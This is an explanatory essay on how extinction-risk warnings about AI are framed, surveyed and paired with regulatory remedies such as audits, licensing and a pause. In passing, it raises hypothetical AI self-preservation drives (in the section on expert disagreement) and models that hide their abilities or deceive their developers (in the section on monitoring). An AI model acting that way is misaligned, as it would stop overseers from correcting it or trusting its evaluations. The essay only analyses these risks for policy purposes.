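The table breaks five warnings into their parts. Evan Hubinger's warning appeared in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (Tom's Hardware). The warning from Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, appeared in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (The Jerusalem Post). Chivers (2026) quoted Paul Christiano's recent warning in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Christiano's older warning and Daniel Kokotajlo's come from Alexander.

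| Speaker | Figure | Event | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | None given |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | No date given | None given |
| Christiano, older | 50% | "Doom" | Shortly after human-level AI | Human-level AI arrives |
| Christiano, September 2026 | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control | "The very near term" | None given |
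| Kokotajlo | About 80% | AI kills everyone | No date given | None given |

Losing control of AI is different from going extinct, since people might survive alongside machines they could no longer direct. But Chivers's headline presents Christiano's words as support for an extinction warning. "Meaningful risk" is also hard to interpret, because one reader may take it to mean 1% and another 30%.

A missing deadline can hide a large disagreement. Suppose the risk of extinction were 10% in every decade. Over a century it would add up to about 65%:

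1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Someone who means 10% over all of future history is therefore much less worried than Hubinger, although both say "10%". The real risk wouldn't stay constant from decade to decade, so the calculation shows only how much the deadline matters.

Christiano's 50% applies only if human-level AI arrives. To get an overall figure, a listener has to multiply:

chance of doom = chance that human-level AI arrives × chance of doom if it does

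If the risk is 50% on the condition that human-level AI arrives within a decade, someone who thinks that arrival is 80% likely gets an overall risk of about 40%, and someone who thinks it is 20% likely gets about 10%. A journalist who leaves out the condition makes the warning sound stronger than it was. Speakers can also leave out a condition about policy. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answered a question about "unimpeded" AI development, so a person who gave 50% might have given a much lower figure if asked to allow for government intervention.

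Most of these numbers are informed guesses. Forecasters can do better with smaller events that they define in advance, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* illustrates. One of its questions concerned governments restricting the release of an AI system. A government then suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the institute ruled that this didn't count because the models had already been released. Keeping to the question's wording stops forecasters from deciding afterwards what they had meant, though it may seem pedantic. Nobody would be alive to check a forecast of extinction that came true, so people who make one should also forecast events that the public could check.

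### What the survey of AI researchers supports

Speakers who don't want to rely on their own guess often cite the 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which over half the AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The survey supports only some of the claims commonly based on that result.

| Sentence | Does the survey support it? |
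|---|---|
| Most researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly permanent | Yes |
| Most AI researchers expect AI to wipe out humanity | No, because a 10% chance is far from an expectation |
| There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone | No, because the survey measured opinions, and people can be disempowered without dying |
| Hardly any AI researchers take extinction seriously | No, the result contradicts it |

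*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round of a survey, with 2,778 researchers taking part. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has published more about how it ran the survey. Each person was randomly given one of three versions of the extinction question. One asked about AI advances in general, one added "within the next 100 years", and one asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 5% for the first two and 10% for the last. The higher figure is odd because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be likelier than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a speaker shouldn't make much of the difference between 5% and 10%.

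The choice of average matters more. Among the 1,321 people who answered the general version, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. A campaigner can truthfully cite the mean and an opponent the median, so an honest speaker would give both.

### Objections to the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected criticisms of the survey's 2023 round. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, objected that it left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected it attracted junior people and people keen to be heard. Others pointed to funding from groups connected with effective altruism. The article's title is stronger than its contents, which show that the survey may have been biased but don't establish by how much.

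In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano tried to estimate how much response bias could affect the results. About 40% of respondents had put the risk at 10% or more. He considered a case in which worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, which would make the true share about 20%. For example, if 180 of the 1,000 researchers who receive a survey are worried, and 30% of them reply compared with 10% of the rest, there are 54 worried replies and 82 others, so about 40% of replies come from worried researchers. With the same bias, the half reported in the 2024 round would correspond to a true share of 25%.

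Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a bias this large is unlikely. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. Some groups were less likely to take part. Women, for example, replied at about two-thirds of the usual rate, but they were only around a tenth of the researchers invited. Her best evidence is that people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so campaigners can't have produced that figure.

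This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it weakens the survey in another way. If people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else, the 5% may not reflect much expertise. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI research association, declined to take part and doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Grace largely accepts this. She says the survey's forecasts shouldn't be treated as reliable, and she thinks it is useful mainly because many people had assumed that nobody working in AI was worried.

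Critics also disliked the questions. Dietterich thought many of them took a "doomer" perspective, and some asked people to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted answering the survey because it never specified how AI would cause extinction. Grace replies that half the respondents rated everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. That reduces the concern about question order but doesn't answer van Erven's complaint, since two people who both answer 10% may be imagining quite different disasters. Grace admits that many respondents may have had something other than literal extinction in mind.

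The format of the answer may matter even more than the wording. In a separate study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, people read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimate as "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. Grace knows of no other study with this finding. She adds that a person who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would have written 0 or 1, not 5. She is probably right that most respondents didn't mean one in a million, but the result is another reason not to treat 5% as a measurement.

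### Why experts disagree

Experts' estimates of the existential risk from AI range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, examined the source of such gaps and found that the answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, and the other saw it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Academics' average agreement with the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" was 2.9 on a five-point scale, and safety researchers' was 1.3.

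In the survey, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both (77 + 43 − 100). The two views are compatible, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern. Someone who warns these experts about AI might do well to start by granting that some warnings are exaggerated.

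Field also found that the least worried experts knew least about AI safety research, and suggested that teaching them its basic concepts would help. But their lack of worry could explain their lack of knowledge, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Only 10% of the people he contacted replied, and most of the roughly ten safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

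He overclaims a little in his abstract too. He reports that only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. According to the paper's table, 37% knew at least a little about it.

### Admitting uncertainty

A speaker who reports all this honestly may worry that listeners will trust her less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, 5,780 people read about topics such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw only a single number, while others also saw a numerical range or a sentence saying that the true figure might be somewhat higher or lower.

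People noticed the uncertainty whether it was expressed in words or as a numerical range, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Verbal hedges caused most of that loss, and numerical ranges caused little or none, perhaps because readers infer from a range that somebody has worked out how wrong the figure could be, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" leaves them to guess.

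These experiments concerned official statistics, for which analysts can calculate a range. Nobody can calculate one for the risk of extinction, and a campaigner who writes "between 5% and 20%" may give the impression that she did. She can instead say where the numbers come from, for example that researchers in one survey gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16%. We don't know whether this protects trust as well as a calculated range does.

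### Results that outsiders can check

A speaker needs less trust from her audience when other people can check what she says. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published mathematical results about lattice cryptography that an unreleased Claude model had found. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers designed it to withstand quantum computers. The main result was a new attack on the kind of lattice behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Record reported that a computer had checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. Even a reader who considers Anthropic dishonest can therefore accept the proofs, though she can't tell from them whether her bank is safe.

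To answer that, she can turn to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside specialists, several of whom had received the results two weeks earlier. They explain that the attack's cost grows roughly as

n^(c × log n)

where n is the size of each component of the lattice and c depends on how many components there are. For very large n, this is far cheaper than earlier attacks. But the two standards keep n at 256 and become more secure by adding components, not by enlarging them. At that size the new attack is much more expensive than the old ones. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, wouldn't come close to completing it.

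The panel therefore advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards and warned that researchers would probably improve the attack soon. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reached much the same conclusion for a general audience. Readers still have to trust the panel, but any cryptographer can examine the same papers and contradict the panel.

By contrast, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that same week, on 5 December, about separate weaknesses that both companies had found in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. The companies said these posed no immediate threat to the public, but withheld their methods and didn't name the systems affected. People online filled the gap with rumours that common encryption was already broken and that banks had days or weeks left, as Johnson (2026) describes in *OpenAI, Anthropic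 say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

The companies had a good reason for secrecy, since details could help attackers, and they had told the US government. Their promise to move their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027 also suggests they take the problem seriously. But the public has to trust the companies or the government about both the danger and the reassurance. The companies could have reduced the need for trust by letting a panel like CIRG examine the findings in confidence and publish a judgement of how serious they were.

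In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before others had similar tools. David Sacks accused Anthropic of selling fear but conceded that this danger looked real. He could say so without thinking better of Anthropic, because the people who maintain a program can test for themselves whether a reported flaw exists.

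In November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so about 4% of the total had a fix. A fix is good evidence that a flaw was real, because a maintainer had to agree that something needed changing. Many maintainers are volunteers with more reports than they can handle, so a missing fix is much weaker evidence of a false alarm. The count therefore supports saying that the project led to at least a couple of hundred repairs, but not that Mythos found 5,000 serious flaws or that 96% of its reports were worthless.

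Companies can also state the limits of a finding themselves. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The summary called these "substantial research advances" and added in the same sentence that they affected no systems in use, so even a hurried journalist would have found it hard to quote the claim without noticing its limit.

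### Rewriting two claims

Here is an invented claim of the kind that spread in early December 2026:

> AI has broken the encryption that protects your bank account.

The evidence supports something less dramatic:

> Anthropic and OpenAI say their AI models have found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they haven't published the details, so outsiders can't check. The US government wants everyone to move to newer systems faster.

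The new version is still alarming. It names the people making the claim, keeps their reassurance and makes clear what nobody outside can confirm.

Fear of exaggerating can also lead a careful speaker to understate the risk. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but their six-month predictions would have been quite accurate if stretched to between 6 and 18 months. These results show that playing down what the companies say isn't automatically more accurate, but they concern AI's abilities, so they don't show that high estimates of extinction risk are right.

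An over-hedged sentence about extinction might read:

> Some commentators have suggested that AI could potentially pose certain long-term risks, although this remains uncertain.

Almost nobody could disagree with it, and a reader learns nothing about who is worried or how much. The survey allows a much stronger statement:

In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently powerless. Their estimates are guesses, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, but the fear is common among people who study AI.

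## Choosing a remedy that does not put the speaker in charge

People can reject an accurate warning about AI because they dislike the remedy the speaker proposes. Someone who hates the idea of a federal AI agency has a reason to hope that AI isn't dangerous. If he also hears that the speaker's company would help run the agency, he may conclude that she described the danger to get the agency created.

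### Doubting a problem because of its solution

Campbell and Kay's *Solution Aversion* (2014) tested whether people doubt a problem more when they dislike the proposed solution. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a scientific statement about how far global temperatures would rise and a policy for dealing with the rise. When the policy was government regulation, such as a carbon tax, 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when the policy relied on the free market (Duke Today, *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently*, 2014). Democrats' answers didn't depend on the policy.

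Liberals did something similar in an experiment about crime. People who supported gun control were more sceptical that violent break-ins were a problem when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. Some people in these experiments may have been objecting to the policy rather than reporting what they believed, but a speaker would face a hostile audience either way.

Dan Kahan and colleagues found a related effect among 3,000 people in the United States and England. According to the World Economic Forum's *Will geoengineering end the debate over climate change?* (2015), people who read about geoengineering (large-scale projects to cool the planet) were less divided over the evidence for climate change than those who read about limits on emissions. Those who read about limits were more divided than a control group. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate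 polarization?*, objected that the text about geoengineering was unrealistic. If he is right, the experiment shows the effect of an invented easy solution, which an honest campaigner may not be able to offer.

In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) paired issues that didn't divide Americans politically with liberal or conservative solutions. In four experiments, people played down an issue when they disliked the solution and exaggerated it when they liked the solution. This should worry people who warn about AI, because Democrats and Republicans still differ only modestly on strict regulation, and a remedy that seems to belong to one party could widen the gap. But two of the three researchers also ran the original experiments, so this isn't an independent replication.

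The 33-point difference among Republicans is probably much larger than a campaigner could hope for. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little between the parties.

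Nobody seems to have repeated Campbell and Kay's experiment with a warning about AI. The closest evidence is about which remedies people prefer. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented plans for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan if it put safety ahead of innovation, but only about 3 points more likely if it gave authority to government instead of letting companies regulate themselves. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese people preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred the companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People's preferences did not differ between left and right, so in December 2025 AI regulation was apparently not yet a partisan question for most people.

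Solution aversion is a poor way to reason, because disliking a carbon tax is not evidence about how fast the planet is warming. Listeners reason better when they use the remedy to judge the speaker's motive. A company head who asks for a regulator that could shut down his best product has less to gain from raising a false alarm than one who asks to write the rules himself.

### Five questions about a remedy

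Both the speaker and the listener can put the same questions to any proposal:

- Who decides? Whoever makes the final decision gains power, whatever the proposal calls them.
- Who pays? The cost matters most as a share of what each company earns.
- Who is shut out? A rule can keep new companies out of the market without mentioning them.
- Who can check? Somebody outside the company needs enough access to find out whether it is complying.
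- How does it end? Without an expiry date or a condition for lifting it, an emergency measure can become permanent.

The answers below are judgements about the main remedies of 2025 and 2026.

| Remedy | Who decides | Who pays | Who is shut out | Who can check | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks (California, New York) | Each company, about its own framework | Large developers | Hardly anyone | Anyone can read them, but few can confirm them | Legislators change the law |
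| Independent audits (Illinois) | The company, once it has heard from the auditor | Large developers | Possibly mid-sized developers | The auditor | Legislators change the law |
| Voluntary evaluators inside companies | The company | Whoever funds the evaluators | Nobody | The evaluators, as far as the company lets them | The company withdraws access |
| Government power to block models | Officials | Developers, and customers who have to wait | Developers who can't afford a delay | Courts and Congress | Depends on the law |
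| Pacing agreed among companies | Company heads | Customers, who wait for better models | Anyone not invited to the talks | Only members, unless they admit outsiders | A member leaves |
| A general pause | Governments | The whole industry and its users | Companies that haven't caught up | Inspectors with access to data centres | Someone judges AI safe enough |

### Safety frameworks, audits and small companies

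California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Because each company writes its own framework, these laws give officials very little power over what AI companies build. That makes the laws hard to call a power grab, but it also lets a company comply by publishing weak promises and keeping them.

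Illinois gives outsiders a bigger role. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Quinnipiac found that independent safety standards are also popular with the public.

These laws target large developers. Dario Amodei relied on this in August 2026, when he defended Anthropic on X against the charge of regulatory capture. He wrote that the company tries to propose rules that slow down the leading developers and help smaller ones, citing SB 53, which spares companies with less than $500 million in revenue. That is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups.

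This answer is weaker for mid-sized competitors. Suppose that audits and paperwork cost every covered company $20 million a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by August, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), so it would spend about 0.03% of its revenue. A competitor with $600 million in revenue would spend about 3.3%, more than 100 times the share. Legislators could reduce this difference by making the requirements stricter as companies grow.

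A revenue threshold can also leave out a dangerous company. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale has almost no revenue, but it could train a very capable model. Legislators can cover it by basing the threshold on training costs or computing power instead, though the rule would then apply to some of the challengers that the revenue threshold was meant to protect.

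The fines are small for the biggest companies. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its August rate. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would need more than 17 hours to take in that much. So the fine matters most to the smallest companies the law covers, which is the opposite of what Amodei says he wants.

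### Monitoring without penalties

Monitoring leaves companies in charge unless somebody can punish them, which was Dave Karpf's main objection to putting evaluators inside the laboratories. Amodei had suggested METR for the job. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". An evaluator who found a new model hiding its abilities could therefore write an alarming report but couldn't stop the release.

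This objection is strong against the voluntary arrangement, which is the only one Anthropic can set up by itself, but weaker against the legislation the company has asked for. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposed that governments set standards for evaluators, ensure they have funding, and be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

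The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes how the framework tries to keep evaluators impartial. Developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient evaluator. Since the developer would still hire the evaluator, "no financial ties" presumably means none apart from the fee.

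There is good evidence that it matters who assigns an auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Smoke is much easier to measure than whether an AI model might deceive its developers, but AI auditors have the same reason as pollution auditors to please a client who chose them.

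Karpf prefers enforcement that companies don't design. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who pointed out that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. David Sacks also prefers liability to government approval, although he and Karpf agree on little else. Under liability, a court decides, the company responsible pays, and nobody needs permission to release a model. This makes liability a promising remedy for AI-powered hacking or fraud, but a poor one for the worst dangers, because no company could pay for the damage.

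### A licensing office for AI

Sacks objects that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn reports that Sacks predicts models would wait in long queues for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, pulled ahead. Sacks also thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

He has a serious point about incentives. Officials have good reason to delay, because one who approves a model that later helps a terrorist will face a congressional hearing, while one who holds back a useful model for six months will probably never hear from the people it would have helped. A president could also use the power to block models against a company he disliked.

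The US government has already used a similar power without a licensing office. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to Kahn, this helped prompt the British government to study how losing access to the best American models would affect its economy. Sacks could argue that a permanent office would make such decisions routine. But a law could also limit them by stating the criteria in advance and letting companies appeal to a court.

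Kahn replies to Sacks that many regulated industries do well. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and the United States won the Cold War while strictly controlling nuclear material. He adds that some of China's AI laws are already stricter than America's. These examples are a good answer to the claim that regulation must cripple an industry. But a restaurant inspector can recognize a dirty kitchen, while there is no agreed test for whether an AI model will escape human control.

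The same gap appears in the companies' own proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a plan by OpenAI specified preemption (federal rules overriding state ones) far more fully than how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. Without agreed tests, officials would have to use their own discretion. The companies with the most lobbyists would be best placed to influence them, which should worry Karpf as much as Sacks.

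Amodei defends himself by arguing that AI concentrates power even without regulation, because the best models need enormous amounts of computing power. In his August post, he compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice. He wants the government to test the most advanced models more rigorously than those of companies trying to catch up, and to leave room for open-weights models, which anyone can download and run.

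Rules like these would place some burden on Anthropic, provided lawmakers kept the lighter treatment for challengers. Amodei also supports a proposal by Demis Hassabis for a body like FINRA, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. This raises Karpf's problem again, because an industry body needs a strong government supervisor to stop its largest members from controlling it.

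Amodei hasn't won over many of his critics. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that his proposals would bring new accusations of locking in Anthropic's dominance. After he published a fuller plan in November, Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

### When competitors agree to slow down

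On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers then get less for their money. A concern for safety doesn't automatically excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. But the subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one.

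TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out on 16 September that nobody involved had said which model would arrive later. The omission made the executives look less serious about slowing down and made it harder for subscribers to say what they had lost.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. A suspicious listener could describe the waiver as permission for rivals to plan together how slowly to improve their products, though companies that wanted a secret cartel would be unlikely to ask the government first.

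Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would keep regulators in control, though it generally wouldn't stop customers from bringing their own lawsuits. If Congress did grant a waiver, it could require that officials attend the meetings it covers, that a record of them be published, and that the waiver expire after a year.

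Companies that want a binding speed limit on AI development would do better to ask Congress to impose one. Elected politicians would then make the decision, and companies outside the talks could argue against it in public. American companies can generally lobby for a rule even when it would harm their rivals, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that railroads hadn't broken antitrust law by campaigning for laws that would hurt the trucking industry.

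### A general pause

The main difficulty with a general pause is how it would end, because whoever certified that development could safely resume would have enormous power. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence calls for strong public support and broad scientific agreement, but doesn't specify who would measure them.

A pause on all companies could also protect the leading one by stopping the others from catching up. In August, Amodei described a different design, in which only development of the best models would slow while others caught up, and wrote that this would hurt the leading laboratories' business. That is hard to reconcile with his assurance in September that companies could slow down without losing their commercial advantage. He may have been thinking of different agreements, but people can't judge whether Anthropic would gain from a slowdown without knowing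 which one it is lobbying for.

### Arguing openly for a remedy that helps the speaker

In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the CFCs that were damaging the ozone layer, announced its support for international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, but the limits were right anyway, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Opposing them because DuPont stood to gain would have been a serious mistake.

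The speaker's gain is still a reason to look for another rule that protects people equally well without favouring her. If Anthropic benefits from compulsory testing because it already does the tests, lawmakers can keep the tests and change who chooses the evaluators. If they can't find an alternative that protects people as well, they should accept that Anthropic will benefit.

A speaker can make a warning easier to accept by describing the danger separately from the remedy and offering more than one remedy. Campbell and Kay's results suggest that a listener who hates licensing would then have less reason to deny the danger. But the speaker shouldn't choose a remedy just because the audience likes it. If she thinks only a pause would prevent a catastrophe, she misleads people by telling them liability would be enough.

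An Anthropic lobbyist could put the case to Congress like this:

> Anthropic would gain from this rule, because we already run the tests it requires and some of our competitors don't. To reduce that advantage, the government should choose the evaluators, and fines should rise with revenue so that companies like ours pay more. The law should expire after three years unless you renew it. If you think a licensing office is too dangerous, you could make us liable for the harm our models do, although that would do little to prevent a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

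Members of Congress could then question her about each of these terms. If Anthropic later lobbied against the larger fines or the expiry date, that would give them a much better reason to suspect its motives than its request for regulation did.
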